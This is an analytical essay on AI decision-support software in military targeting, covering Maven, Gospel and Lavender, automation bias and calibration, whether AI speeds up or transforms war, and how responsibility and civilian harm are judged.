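# Military AI in war: whether it speeds up existing practice, when commanders trust it too much, and who is blamed

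## How targets are chosen and where AI enters

A military decision-support system is software that analyses data and recommends targets or plans, leaving the decision to a person. Engineers have built these systems since the 1970s. Early ones relied on intricate decision trees, according to *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026); newer ones learn patterns from large amounts of data. Israel has used them in Gaza, Ukraine against Russia, and the United States in its war against Iran. People who study these wars disagree about whether the software changes how armies fight or mainly lets them do the same things faster and on a larger scale. They also disagree about when officers trust its output too much, and about whom to blame when a strike it helped to prepare kills civilians.

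Much of the argument concerns a few systems. Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds for the Pentagon, puts surveillance and intelligence data on one map, marks possible targets and helps users match weapons to them. Gospel, an Israeli system, proposes buildings and other structures as targets. Lavender, also Israeli, scores people by how likely they seem to pose a threat and ranks them for possible attack.

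### The targeting cycle, with an invented warehouse

The targeting cycle runs from setting aims, through finding and checking a target, to striking it and assessing the result. US doctrine divides it into six phases: the commander's objectives and guidance, target development, analysis of what the available weapons could do, the commander's decision, mission planning and execution, and assessment (Joint Chiefs of Staff, *Joint Publication 3-60*, 2018). The phases can overlap. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021) has almost the same scheme.

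In a hypothetical case, an air force suspects that its enemy stores rockets in a warehouse on the edge of a port town. A small clinic stands eighty metres away. The commander has already named rocket stores as a priority, so the staff are looking for them.

An analyst starts from a record in an intelligence database, such as one for a warehouse suspected of storing rockets. The record has an identification code and a folder of what the force knows about the building, covering its location, purpose and importance, and any legal notes. A decision-support system can propose the warehouse as a target, for instance by connecting intercepted phone calls with truck movements, and can bring scattered records together on one screen. The analyst still has to judge whether the evidence justifies calling it a rocket store. NATO's definition of positive identification requires both function and location,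 and it is easy to get one right and the other wrong, for example by having coordinates accurate to the metre for a warehouse that the rockets left three years ago.

Someone then has to check recent images, but there are too many for any staff to look at them all. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), cites a 2022 estimate by an executive at Maxar, a satellite company, that one analyst would need 85 years to go through a single day of the company's images. Software can do the first pass. In Maven, it draws a yellow box around each object it detects, and a user confirms or corrects the label. The user also has to notice things that nobody trained the software to find, such as patients queuing at the warehouse's side door.

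A commander who thinks a target building may have been misidentified can ask the wider intelligence agencies to vet it. US doctrine makes this optional because vetting every target would overwhelm the agencies. If the agencies have doubts, the commander does not have to act on them.

**The no-strike list** names places that law or policy protects from attack, such as hospitals, schools and religious sites. The clinic should be on it. A program can instantly compare the warehouse's coordinates with the list and warn of a protected site nearby, but it will miss a clinic that opened last spring if nobody has added it, so people have to keep the list current. Officers also validate the target at this stage, which means checking that it fits the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement (the force's own orders on when it may shoot).

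**Estimating civilian harm.** Trained and certified staff estimate how many civilians a given weapon would probably kill or injure and what else it would damage. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, a commentary from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) in London, includes these estimates among the tasks that AI tools now assist. In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways imagine a case in which a target is about to move and an analyst asks the system for options that use only the aircraft already overhead. The system offers a munition with a larger blast radius and a new estimate of the harm. The officers must then weigh the chance that the target escapes against the added danger to civilians. In the warehouse example, a larger blast might reach the clinic.

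The Joint Chiefs rule out using the estimate to decide on a strike "solely through a mechanistic or numeric process". If the expected harm exceeds the regional command's limit, the decision goes up to the Secretary of Defense or the President.

A military lawyer advises on whether the warehouse is a lawful military objective and whether the expected civilian harm is proportionate to the military gain. The lawyer does not decide whether to strike. RUSI's list of AI-assisted tasks does not include legal review, though software may well have produced much of the folder and the estimate that the lawyer reads. Allies disagree about what to do when in doubt. Under NATO's doctrine, officers who are unsure whether a normally civilian object is helping the enemy must presume that it is not. The United States entered a formal reservation, arguing that customary law contains no such presumption and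 that adopting one might demand more certainty than combat allows.

**Approval and strike.** The commander approves a ranked list of targets, and the warehouse may be one of many on it. Maven can propose aircraft or other weapons for a target and rank them by time to strike, distance and fuel. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, a user then orders the strike from the same screen. People still authorise the strike, and the unit that receives the order still plans the mission.

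**Assessment.** After the strike, software can help compare images from before and after, but a person has to judge whether the building held rockets and whether to hit it again. NATO doctrine also calls for tracking civilian casualties at this stage to inform later operations. If the warehouse turns out to have been a furniture store, someone should correct the record the analyst started from.

Armed forces call this slower process deliberate targeting. In dynamic targeting, the staff handle targets that appear or become urgent during the current period of operations, usually 24 hours. The same standards of care apply, but the Joint Chiefs accept that the staff may know less about these targets before striking them.

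### What the word "AI" covers

None of this software is an autonomous weapon. The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), reserves that term for a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* says the distinction depends on judgment about the target. A missile that steers itself to a warehouse an officer has picked is therefore semi-autonomous. The program that suggested the warehouse is neither kind of weapon, and Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out that the directive does not cover it.

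They consider this a serious gap because, in their view, a ranked list has already shaped the choice by the time an officer sees it, so the officer's signature is weaker evidence of human choice than it seems. They may be right, though how far depends on what officers do with such lists. The distinction is still worth keeping because a person can refuse a decision-support system's recommendation, and researchers can measure how often that happens and whether the refusals were sound.

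Within decision support, several technologies do different work and go wrong in different ways.

Computer vision finds and labels objects in images and video. It typically errs by mislabeling an object, such as marking a water tanker as a rocket truck, or by failing to label it.

Data fusion combines many sources into one picture. US Central Command's version of Maven drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to CSIS. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes the Pentagon's AI chief as saying that Maven replaced "six, eight, ten" separate systems. An analyst who once carried printouts between terminals can now see everything on one map. But outdated records can reach the map just as easily, and they may look no different from current ones.

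Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, work mainly with text. Inside Maven, they answer questions in plain English, summarise documents and suggest courses of action. Anthropic's model Claude was the first to do this there. A former Maven technology chief has also described language models looking for patterns across thousands of computer-vision detections. Language models' errors are often harder to spot than a misplaced box in a computer-vision image, because a false statement can be fluent and plausible.

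Maven contains all of these, and a Pentagon official put its number of users above 100,000 in September 2026 (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Saying only that a force "used AI" in a strike leaves open whether a program recognised a vehicle, copied an old database entry or wrote a summary. Wood and colleagues recommend dropping the word "AI" from such debates wherever possible, because a criticism of one kind of system often does not apply to another.

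### Relying too much, relying too little, and being too sure

Automation bias means relying on an automated recommendation more than its accuracy warrants. Following earlier research, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) divides it into two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice. For example, the system labels a warehouse a rocket store, and an officer approves the strike even though a photograph in the folder shows sofas on the loading dock. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because no alert came. For example, the system gives no warning about a clinic, so nobody checks whether one is there.

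Algorithm aversion is the opposite failure, in which a person rejects an automated recommendation they should have followed. For example, an officer might dismiss a correct warning about the clinic because he believes computers always raise false alarms. This aversion can persist even when people have evidence that the algorithm is more reliable than the alternative.

Automation bias is harder to distinguish from sensible reliance than the definitions suggest. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 studies of how people use AI advice, counts each acceptance of incorrect advice as over-reliance and each rejection of correct advice as under-reliance. Suppose a system identifies 95 of 100 buildings correctly and an officer working alone would identify 80. An officer who accepts every suggestion gets 95 right, but the other five still count as over-reliance.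 Those five are automation bias if the officer missed a reason to doubt the system in the buildings' folders, such as a photograph of sofas that contradicted its identification. If the folders contained no such reason, relying on the system was reasonable even though it was wrong five times.

Calibration concerns a person's own certainty. It is the match between how sure people say they are and how often they are right. A well-calibrated officer who is 90% sure of each of a large batch of identifications gets about nine in ten of them right. Overconfidence is being more certain than one's record of being right justifies, and it has a simple measure:

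overconfidence = mean stated confidence − share correct

An officer who is 90% sure of each of 100 identifications and gets 70 right is overconfident by 20 points (90 − 70). A negative result means underconfidence. Because the measure is an average, errors in opposite directions can cancel out. A second officer might be 90% sure about each of fifty buildings and 50% sure about each of another fifty, and get 35 right in each batch. Mean confidence and the share correct are both 70%, so the measure is zero. Yet this officer is poorly calibrated, because he or she is 20 points overconfident about the first batch and 20 points underconfident about the second.

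People often run together following a system's advice, trusting the system and being too sure of one's own decision. They can come apart completely.

Trust is an attitude, while following advice is behaviour that an observer can record. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022), a paper on AI systems that explain their outputs, adopts an older definition of trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone reach a goal when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Researchers usually measure trust by asking people about it. An officer who thinks little of the software may still accept its suggestions because forty folders need a decision before dusk, and one who admires it may still check every suggestion.

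Experiments also show a gap between trust and reliance. In *Why not both?* (2023), people made predictions and could change them after seeing a model's answer. In the trials where they switched, their trust scores were about 5.5% higher than in the others, while their reliance scores were 33% higher. The comparison is only descriptive, but it suggests that a change of mind is a poor measure of trust. *Are You Really Sure?* (2024) also warns that higher self-reported trust does not necessarily mean better use of advice, and it treats the calibration of people's confidence in themselves as a separate matter.

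People can be overconfident without using a computer. The officer who was 90% sure and 70% right might have worked from paper maps. When officers do use a computer, overconfidence can lead them to reject its advice or to trust it too much. An officer too sure of his own judgment may overrule a correct warning, which looks like distrust of machines from the outside. Another may accept the system's wrong answer and report being 99% certain of it, which is both automation bias and overconfidence. A questionnaire about trust would not detect either case, and a log of approvals would record what the officers did but not how sure they were. To separate these explanations, an experimenter has to record the person's judgment before the advice, the advice itself, the person's decision afterwards, and how certain the person felt both times.

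## The case that AI speeds up war without changing it, and the case against

The acceleration thesis is that AI makes existing ways of fighting faster and larger without changing their logic. The transformation thesis is that AI changes who or what decides, which options exist, or what wins wars. Supporters of each can look at the same headquarters and conclude that they are right, so it helps to decide beforehand what would count as evidence for each thesis.

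In the earlier example of the suspected rocket warehouse, suppose software cuts the time from first suspicion to approved strike from ten hours to four. The staff can then get through five such buildings in the time two used to take. If the same officers weigh the same things and can still reject a strike, the software has sped up the practice without changing it, no matter how many buildings they get through.

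AI transforms war, rather than just speeding it up, if the officer who signs off has no real chance to refuse, because the decision has then moved to the software or to whoever set its thresholds. It would also transform war if it changed the options commanders see. A commander who once chose between bombing a warehouse, stopping the trucks on the road and watching for another week might now see only the bombing. The change could also be for the better, if the software found a plan that no staff would have found in time. Finally, AI would transform war if armies won because of their software where they would once have lost for lack of troops, shells or skill.

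AI could easily change who decides without changing who wins, and a good part of the dispute consists of people answering different questions.

They also disagree about how big a change must be to count as a revolution. Stephen Biddle, a political scientist at Columbia University, argues in *Why new tech hasn't revolutionized warfare in Ukraine* (2023) that a revolution requires dramatic, discontinuous change, not the ordinary updating of doctrine and equipment. Few technologies have met such a standard. The Marine Corps Association's *What Military Revolution?* notes that the strategist Andrew Krepinevich counts only ten military revolutions since the 14th century, and that Biddle has listed six inventions whose effect on war people overestimated at the time. That list includes the aeroplane and the atom bomb, so a technology can matter a great deal and still change war less than people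 predicted.

### Cheap prediction and scarce judgment

The best-developed version of the view that AI speeds up war without changing it comes from economics. In *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), Goldfarb and Lindsay argue that machine learning makes prediction cheaper and so raises the value of good data and clear judgment, which prediction needs alongside it. Their earlier essay, *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020), divides a decision into four parts: data, prediction, judgment and action. Prediction here means filling in missing information from the information at hand, so it includes recognising a rocket truck in a photograph as well as forecasting the weather. Judgment means deciding what the possible outcomes are worth. Software might put the chance that a warehouse holds rockets at 90%, but more data will not settle how much danger to a nearby clinic those rockets would justify.

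When AI makes predictions easier to produce, the demand for human judgment increases, since somebody has to decide what to do about each prediction. But a machine can take over the whole task when good data are plentiful and officers can write their judgment down in advance, in the form "if X, do Y". Goldfarb and Lindsay expect this in logistics and administration. In combat, they expect poor data and hard judgments. Their example of risky automation is a targeting error, where the goal is clear but the data are bad.

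They also see a historical pattern. Industrial machines took over much of the acting in war, digital networks took over much of the observing, and AI is now taking over some of the interpreting. Each time, the parts of war that machines had not taken over came under more strain. Guided weapons, for instance, let smaller forces do more damage with fewer bombs, but required more complicated command arrangements.

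Goldfarb and Lindsay question whether AI will speed up war at all, so "acceleration" is a slightly unfair label for these arguments. They expect enemies to change whatever problem the software was good at solving, feed it false data, and attack the political unity behind the other side's judgments, which would make wars drag on. In their account, people still make the judgments. But if wars lasted longer because each side was attacking the other's judgment, that would be a considerable change, and could reasonably be called a transformation.

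The economic argument also has a gap. It gives good reason to think that judgment becomes more valuable, but it doesn't guarantee that armies will supply more of it. An army that gets more predictions from AI but has no more people to judge them may give each one less thought.

### Institutions, and a precedent from Vietnam

Jon Lindsay, a former US Navy intelligence officer who now teaches at Georgia Tech, argues in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) that automation succeeds where an institution has already made a task regular, with shared standards, stable procedures and some agreement about goals. He goes through eight conditions that the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell consider favourable to machine learning, and finds that war rarely meets them. Past wars make poor training data, goals shift, and the link between inputs and outputs is unclear.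 Another condition is that whatever the machine learns about must not change quickly, so if AI does speed up war, it undermines a condition of its own success. Armies most easily meet the condition of tolerance for error, because most commanders accept some mistakes as part of fighting.

Lindsay draws on David Parnas, a computer scientist who in the 1980s resigned from a panel advising the Strategic Defense Initiative, the Reagan administration's project to shoot down ballistic missiles automatically. Parnas observed that military software becomes reliable because people keep repairing it in the field. Programmers flew to ships by helicopter and left debugging notes on the walls of trucks that carried computers in Vietnam. A missile war lasting 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for such repairs. Lindsay grants that today's learning systems seem less brittle than the software Parnas knew,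 but he still expects the future of military AI to resemble its past in many ways.

That past includes Igloo White, an American sensor programme of the Vietnam War. In an article republished by Georgia Tech (2026), Lindsay recounts how the programme brought intelligence data together in a central computer. US forces used the computer to coordinate air strikes on North Vietnamese supply lines, but Vietnamese decoys often fooled the system.

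Igloo White supports Lindsay's case for continuity fairly well. It collected signals, combined them in one place and sent aircraft, a sequence that a Maven user would recognise. Deception has also lasted as a countermeasure. *The Triage Trap* (Talbert, 2026) cites open-source accounts of Chinese exercises in the Gobi Desert in which decoy artillery and misleading movements drew strikes away from real weapons, and the deceived side lost about half its force.

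Precedents are only limited evidence, however, that AI speeds up war without changing it. Igloo White shows that a computer was helping to direct bombing half a century ago, but not what happens when a machine produces far more targets than before, across a whole country. NDU Press (2026) goes back further and traces military algorithms to the firing tables of the American Civil War. That is reasonable as history, but if a printed table is a precedent for Lavender, hardly anything could count as new.

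Lindsay argued in 2023 that the most promising military uses of AI were in dull administrative work, but by 2026 US forces were using Maven and Claude at high tempo in combat. His answer, in the Georgia Tech article, is that decades of investment and practice had made American targeting the kind of regular, well-staffed process that automation needs. He may well be right, but if every success is credited to good institutions and every failure to bad ones, no result could prove the theory wrong. It would be more convincing if he used it to predict which armies will get little from the same software.

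### What armies have done with it so far

In *Digital Targeting* (2024), Anthony King, a sociologist of war at the University of Exeter, concludes from two cases that armed forces have used AI mostly to process data, above all for targeting, and very little to automate weapons.

One case is from Liverpool, where a British Army engineer brigade combined waste-water readings, health records and population maps in late 2020 to find the neighbourhoods where people with COVID were going untested. The other is from the American headquarters in Wiesbaden, Germany, which helped Ukraine find Russian command posts in 2022. Staff there used Palantir's software to compare satellite images, intercepted messages and public posts. King thinks this work probably led to the strike of 1 May 2022 on a Russian headquarters near Izyum, which by his account wounded Russia's most senior general, Valery Gerasimov.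 Much of the process remains secret, so this account is a reconstruction. The Liverpool case is also weak evidence about AI in particular, because the brigade did not routinely use machine learning.

In both places the software helped find the enemy (or the virus), which any staff would have tried to do anyway, so it did little more than speed up existing work. King does, however, see a transformation in the organisation. The corps that ran the Wiesbaden headquarters hired a technology executive, set up a data cell of civilians and soldiers, and relied on Palantir engineers to refine the algorithms. In his 2025 book *AI, Automation, and War*, King expects this "military-tech complex" to become as powerful as the military-industrial complex was in the last century. If a company's engineers decide which signals make a building look suspicious, the decision involves people it didn't involve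 before, although no machine is in charge of it.

In a review of the book, Amer Alnajar questions the claim that AI only assists people. He points out that King's own figures from Gaza, where officers reportedly had seconds to confirm a target, make the human role look very small. King argues that when commanders defer to AI, they have collectively chosen to. Alnajar replies that choosing to defer is different from exercising oversight. Both points seem right to the extent that they concern different decisions. Commanders decided how to use the system, but it does not follow that anyone decided whether to strike a particular house.

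Biddle's evidence concerns who wins wars. According to a summary of his argument by Columbia's Saltzman Institute, the tools used in Ukraine are often new but have mostly produced familiar results. Both sides adapted to the new equipment, which cancelled much of its effect, and outcomes came to resemble those of the world wars. Rob Bassett Cross, a panellist at the launch of King's book, made the same observation, the University of Exeter reported. He said Henry V would recognise the muddy fighting on the ground, though it took place beneath something more like Star Wars. Biddle was writing in 2023 about military technology in general. His case is good evidence that new technology had not changed how wars are won by then, but it has little to do with who chooses the targets.

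*AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It's Not* (Denzel, 2026) gives the most detailed account of AI in planning. Christopher Denzel, a Marine Corps planner at US Forces Japan, and his team used Maven and a version of Claude on classified networks to help define what their headquarters was for. This was hard because the headquarters handles military readiness, alliance management, policy and diplomacy at once. The models produced one tidy scheme after another, but each failed at a different point, usually because it put one role above the others. New schemes took almost no effort to produce, so the planners could compare where they failed. They eventually advised the commander to stop looking for a single scheme and accept three separate roles.

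Denzel concludes that someone with authority has to impose priorities, because better analysis will not find them in the data. This fits Goldfarb and Lindsay's argument, although it is one planner's account of one headquarters, with no comparison staff working unaided. The account also contains a warning that supports the opposing case. A model can fit a messy problem to standard doctrine so smoothly that the commander and staff never notice the mismatch. Denzel's team noticed because they asked for many schemes and looked for flaws in them, whereas a hurried staff might have briefed the first one.

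### Where the time goes

How hurried a staff will be depends partly on arithmetic. Computer engineers use a formula called Amdahl's law to work out how much faster a whole job gets when only part of it speeds up:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time that the improvement affects, and s is how many times faster that part becomes.

Suppose the warehouse takes ten hours from start to finish. Six go on searching images and assembling the folder, and four go on checking, legal advice and approval. Software then makes the first six hours of work 100 times faster, so p is 0.6 and s is 100:

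speed-up = 1 / (0.4 + 0.006) ≈ 2.46

Making more than half the work a hundred times faster makes the whole cycle only about two and a half times faster. The cycle now takes just over four hours, and human work takes up more than 98% of that time. Making the software another ten times faster would save about three minutes, while halving the human work would save two hours. An officer ordered to speed up the cycle further could therefore save much time only by cutting the human work.

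A large number of proposed targets creates the same pressure. A staff with 40 hours a day for checking could check ten targets at four hours each. If the software proposed 100 a day, the staff could leave 90 waiting, find ten times as many people, or cut each check to 24 minutes. Goldfarb and Lindsay's claim that AI makes people more important fits a force that looks for more people. Talbert, an Army Reserve officer and data scientist, sees the opposite happening, with operational pressure turning human judgment into a bottleneck to remove. The arithmetic is compatible with both views, because it shows that checking comes under strain but not how an army will respond.

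The example simplifies a real headquarters. It treats the steps as a queue, although the phases of the targeting cycle overlap, and it assumes the human part takes a fixed amount of time, although a well-organised folder can make a check quicker without making it worse. The share that software affects may also be far above 60%. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, credits Maven with letting 20 people do what took 2,000 in 2003. If the formula is applied to labour instead of time, a saving that large requires at least 99% of the old work to have gone to software or vanished. It would be useful to know how much of the old work was checking.

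### Options that never reach the commander

Talbert's own argument is about what he calls the triage trap, in which the software determines which options reach the commander before any check begins. He separates this from automation bias. An officer with automation bias sees two suspicious buildings and picks the wrong one because the system recommends it. In the triage trap, the officer never sees the second building, and the officer's job is reduced to approving the one on the screen.

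Talbert's distinction is less sharp than he suggests, because automation bias already includes errors of omission, such as failing to check for a clinic. But he adds a different view of where the fault lies and so of how to fix it. Teaching officers to be sceptical will not restore an option that someone's settings removed an hour earlier. He wants doctrine to require that systems show competing explanations, alternative targets and their own uncertainty, even if this slows decisions somewhat. He would also hide the software's confidence score until the analyst has recorded a view, and have whoever authorises a strike give a one-sentence reason for it. In missile defence, where there are only seconds to decide, he would relax some of these requirements.

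Others describe the same mechanism in grander terms. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, argue that AI reconfigures agency because it filters information and shapes which options commanders consider feasible. Their essay is one of the plainest statements of the thesis that AI transforms war, but it is an opinion piece and offers no measurements. At the launch of King's book, Simona Soare drew on simulations with armed forces to suggest that AI might soon frame, and perhaps even determine, what a commander thinks.

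One objection is that commanders have never seen everything. Analysts always chose which folders went up the chain, and an officer who relied on Igloo White's computer saw only what its sensors had picked up. Talbert himself says the failure is old and AI speeds up the pressures behind it, which sounds like the acceleration thesis. Software filtering is a real change only if it differs from filtering by staff in some way that matters, and perhaps it does. A commander can ask an analyst what she left out and why, and two analysts will usually leave out different things, while the same program may miss the same things in every headquarters that runs it. However, a program can keep a record of everything it discarded, which no analyst does.

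Talbert's evidence does not settle this. He cites contested reporting about Lavender and two friendly-fire incidents from 2003 in which, as he acknowledges, the alternatives were visible. In his best example, which comes from a training exercise, a man left a hotel by a side exit with his head lowered, and an AI system monitoring the cameras gave that feed a low priority. An analyst later rewound the footage by hand and recognised the man's uneven walk. The system's ranking had hidden the man, but the analyst could still find him because the footage had been kept and another sensor had provided a reason to look.

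Researchers could get better evidence by giving two staffs the same raw intelligence, letting only one use the filter, and asking independent experts whether the options missing from either staff's list deserved the commander's attention. Neither Talbert nor Annett and Giordano report such a comparison.

### A shortage of targets as a restraint

Yahli Shereshevsky and Yuval Shany, two Israeli legal scholars, argue that AI can steeply increase the total destruction in war even if the software never makes a mistake and every strike is lawful. The law of war permits attacks on lawful military targets but does not require an army to attack every one. Armies have left many alone out of moral scruple, because the attack was not worth the trouble, or because they lacked the capacity to find and strike them. AI weakens the limit on capacity. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary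 Battlefields*, illustrates this with a human-led process that finds 100 legitimate targets in a year and an AI system that generates 50 in a day, which is more than 18,000 in a year. Armies then come closer to attacking every target the law permits.

The way the law counts civilian harm makes this worse. Sullivan (2026) points out in *Military AI as 'Abnormal' Technology* that officers assess proportionality one strike at a time, with no running total. If each attack would probably kill two civilians, and officers reasonably find each one proportionate, then 100 attacks kill about 200 civilians and 18,000 attacks kill about 36,000, without anyone breaking the rule.

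The strength of the argument depends on whether targets or munitions were scarcer to begin with. The restraint disappears only where targets were scarcer. An air force short of bombs cannot strike 18,000 targets, and a longer list might let it pick better ones. Nor did a shortage of good targets always spare civilians in the past. Industrial armies bombed whole areas partly because they could not hit particular buildings, as Goldfarb and Lindsay note. Shereshevsky describes the argument as theoretical and says the test is whether states in bitter urban wars would destroy much less without these systems or would go on striking widely up to the limits of human capacity.

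Lindsay thinks lax Israeli rules of engagement probably matter more in Gaza than automation bias. That may be true, but it does not answer Shereshevsky and Shany, whose argument does not depend on automation bias. Permissive rules do limited damage when a force has few targets, as does a long target list under strict rules, but each makes the other more damaging.

Shereshevsky discusses one legal remedy, tightening the proportionality rule for strikes that software helped to prepare. The law could presume such a strike illegal when expected civilian harm passes a fixed threshold, or allow these strikes only against high-value targets. He acknowledges that someone would have to define "high value" and that a defender might respond by moving more of its forces among civilians.

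### Adoption without the usual brakes

Sullivan, a law professor at West Point, mainly examines how quickly armed forces adopt AI. He is responding to Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that AI is a "normal" technology that will spread slowly, as electricity did, because of caution, regulation and the difficulty of changing routines. They make an exception for the military, and Sullivan tries to explain why the military is different.

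His first reason is rivalry. A hospital loses little by waiting for better evidence, but an army that waits may face an enemy that did not. The Pentagon's AI strategy requires the department to accept that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment", and exercises that make no meaningful use of AI may have their funding reviewed. His second reason is that the consequences of mistakes often fall on others. The Pentagon could give Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic contracts worth up to $200 million each because taxpayers bear the loss if some of them fail, and errors on the battlefield often harm civilians. Secrecy removes another check, because outsiders rarely see how a targeting system performs, whereas a judge notices when a chatbot invents a legal citation.

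The historical record gives some support. *AI on the Frontline* (Kreps, 2025) notes that early laser-guided bombs spent years in limited trials or niche roles before they became central to operations. By contrast, Maven went from training its algorithms to live use in under a year, and Ukraine's battlefield-management system Delta receives updates within days.

Armies can adopt AI quickly without being transformed by it. Sullivan's argument matters to the dispute because slow adoption used to give armies time to write doctrine, train people and find faults in the equipment. An enemy who exploits every weakness may also force armies to correct their faults, and Biddle's account of Ukraine is largely about that kind of adaptation. But an enemy exploits the failures that help it win, such as software that keeps missing tanks. The people harmed when software keeps mislabelling clinics have no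 such means of forcing a correction.

### What would settle it

Few of these writers say what would change their minds. Shereshevsky comes closest, with his open question about wars fought without the software. Biddle at least sets a standard, discontinuous change, that others would have to meet. For the rest, readers have to infer the answer from the argument.

| Claim | Finding that should count against it |
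|---|---|
| AI makes human judgment more important (Goldfarb and Lindsay) | Forces that cut back on human judgment do as well or better in a long war against an enemy who adapts |
| Institutions decide what automation achieves (Lindsay) | Badly organised armies gain as much from the same software as well-organised ones |
| New technology has not changed what wins wars (Biddle) | Sides with fewer troops, less ammunition and less skill keep winning through better software, even after opponents adapt |
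| Software decides which options commanders see (Talbert) | Commanders with and without the filter see the same worthwhile options |
| Mass production of lawful targets removes a restraint (Shereshevsky) | Comparable campaigns without the software cause as much destruction |
| Military AI lacks the usual brakes (Sullivan) | Armed forces correct or withdraw failing systems as readily as civilian organisations do |

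Another objection is that "faster" and "different" are not opposites, since enough speed can change the practice itself. For human review, one can estimate roughly where this happens. A person needs some minimum time to open a folder, look at the evidence and form an opinion that might differ from the software's. If that takes 15 minutes for a building like the warehouse, staff with 40 hours a day for checking can make 160 real checks. As the number of targets rises from 10 a day to 160, review becomes quicker and probably worse, but staff can still review every target. At 161, somebody has to approve a building without examining it, or examine one too briefly to form an opinion.

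The process still looks the same at that point. The officer still signs, and the commander who set the pace has still made a choice, as King would insist. But for some of the buildings, only the software has made an assessment. An army could find out how close it was to that point by recording how long each review took and how often officers refused.

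## What campaigns and exercises show about speed and scale

The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed its version of Maven through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, in which troops find practice targets, get approval to strike them and eventually fire live rounds. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024) reports the most quoted figure for Maven's effect, which is that about 20 people in the corps matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had more than 2,000 staff.

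Her team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors and attended an exercise in June 2023. She gives no performance measurements, because US forces still use the system and she considers the details unsuitable for publication. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the corps matched the older cell in targets per day, minutes per target or how often it hit the right targets.

The 2003 figure is uncertain too. The older cell handled time-critical targets, those likely to move or disappear. The U.S. Air Force's *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003), an official tally of the air war, lists 1,966 people at the air operations centre on 21 March 2003. If that is where the 2,000 comes from, Probasco is comparing 20 people practising one job with a whole headquarters that also ran tankers, transport flights and rescues. The tally counts 842 missions against time-sensitive and other fleeting targets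 in 30 days, or about 28 a day.

Some later accounts present Probasco's comparison of staff numbers as a gain in speed. Kahn and colleagues, for example, describe it as a hundredfold cut in the time needed to find a target accurately. Other estimates of the labour saved vary enormously. Colonel Joe O'Callaghan, who led Maven's development at the corps, said that staff could plan an operation on the scale of the Iraq war with a tenth of the people, according to the Ukrainian outlet Hvylya's *Palantir's Maven System Plans Iraq-Scale Operations With a Fraction of the Staff*. Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said that preparing 1,000 targets took 50 to 100 analysts six months in 2003 and one person two weeks in 2026, the Kurdish outlet Rudaw reported. That would be a 650- to 1,300-fold saving in labour. These claims need not contradict each other, because the tasks differ, but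 the largest comes from the company that sells the software.

Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, said in an interview quoted by CSIS that before such tools, analysts spent about 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. If software did all the collecting, the job would take 3% of the old labour, about a 33-fold saving. To reach a hundredfold saving, the staff would also have to cut the time spent on analysis by two-thirds. Cukor's percentages are a rough recollection, and an exercise may not have needed all of the 2,000 people, but a hundredfold saving is still hard to explain by faster collection alone.

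Army leaders want to go further, to 1,000 decisions an hour, counting targets rejected as well as targets chosen. If 20 people shared those decisions equally, each person would have 72 seconds per decision.

Probasco also describes soldiers noticing that the algorithms did worse as the weather changed, and working with developers to improve them. David Parnas thought military software depended on this kind of repair in the field. It was possible here because the developers worked in 90-day cycles tied to the exercises.

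Maven has spread quickly since then. It had about 20,000 users in May 2025, according to CSIS, and more than 100,000 by September 2026. The Pentagon made it a permanent budgeted programme in March 2026 and requested $2.3 billion for it and a related system for the 2027 financial year. These figures show the Pentagon's commitment, but some users may be planning fuel deliveries, and senior officials have been pushing all the services to adopt the system.

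### Three opening days

The United States began its campaign against Iran on 28 February 2026. Two days later General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the attack had struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours (transcript in Iran Watch, *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs*, 2026).

The equivalent figure for Iraq in 1991 is more than 150 targets, according to David Deptula, the attack's main planner, in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *A Turning Point*. The Mitchell Institute (2021) puts the coalition's force that day at nearly a thousand aircraft.

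A clean count for 2003 is harder to find. The main air campaign opened on 21 March with nearly 1,000 strike sorties (flights by single aircraft), according to the U.S. Air Force's *'Shock air forces' hit Iraq* (2003). The German broadcaster DW reported at the time that the plan included several hundred targets and as many as 1,500 bombs and missiles. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Aerospace World Special* gives about 1,400 aim points, though it dates the attack to 19 March. An aim point is the exact spot a weapon should hit, and a single target, such as an airfield, may have dozens. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the Iran campaign, called its opening nearly "double the scale" of the 2003 attack (Manson, 2026, *US military relying on AI as tool to speed Iran operations*). If he meant targets, the 2003 figure would be a little over 500.

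| Opening day | Targets | Forces |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 17 January 1991 | More than 150 | Nearly 1,000 aircraft |
| Iraq, 21 March 2003 | Several hundred planned, perhaps about 500 struck | More than 1,700 sorties, a total that includes 504 cruise missiles |
| Iran, 28 February 2026 | More than 1,000, excluding Israel's strikes | Hundreds of fighters and two carrier groups in the region |

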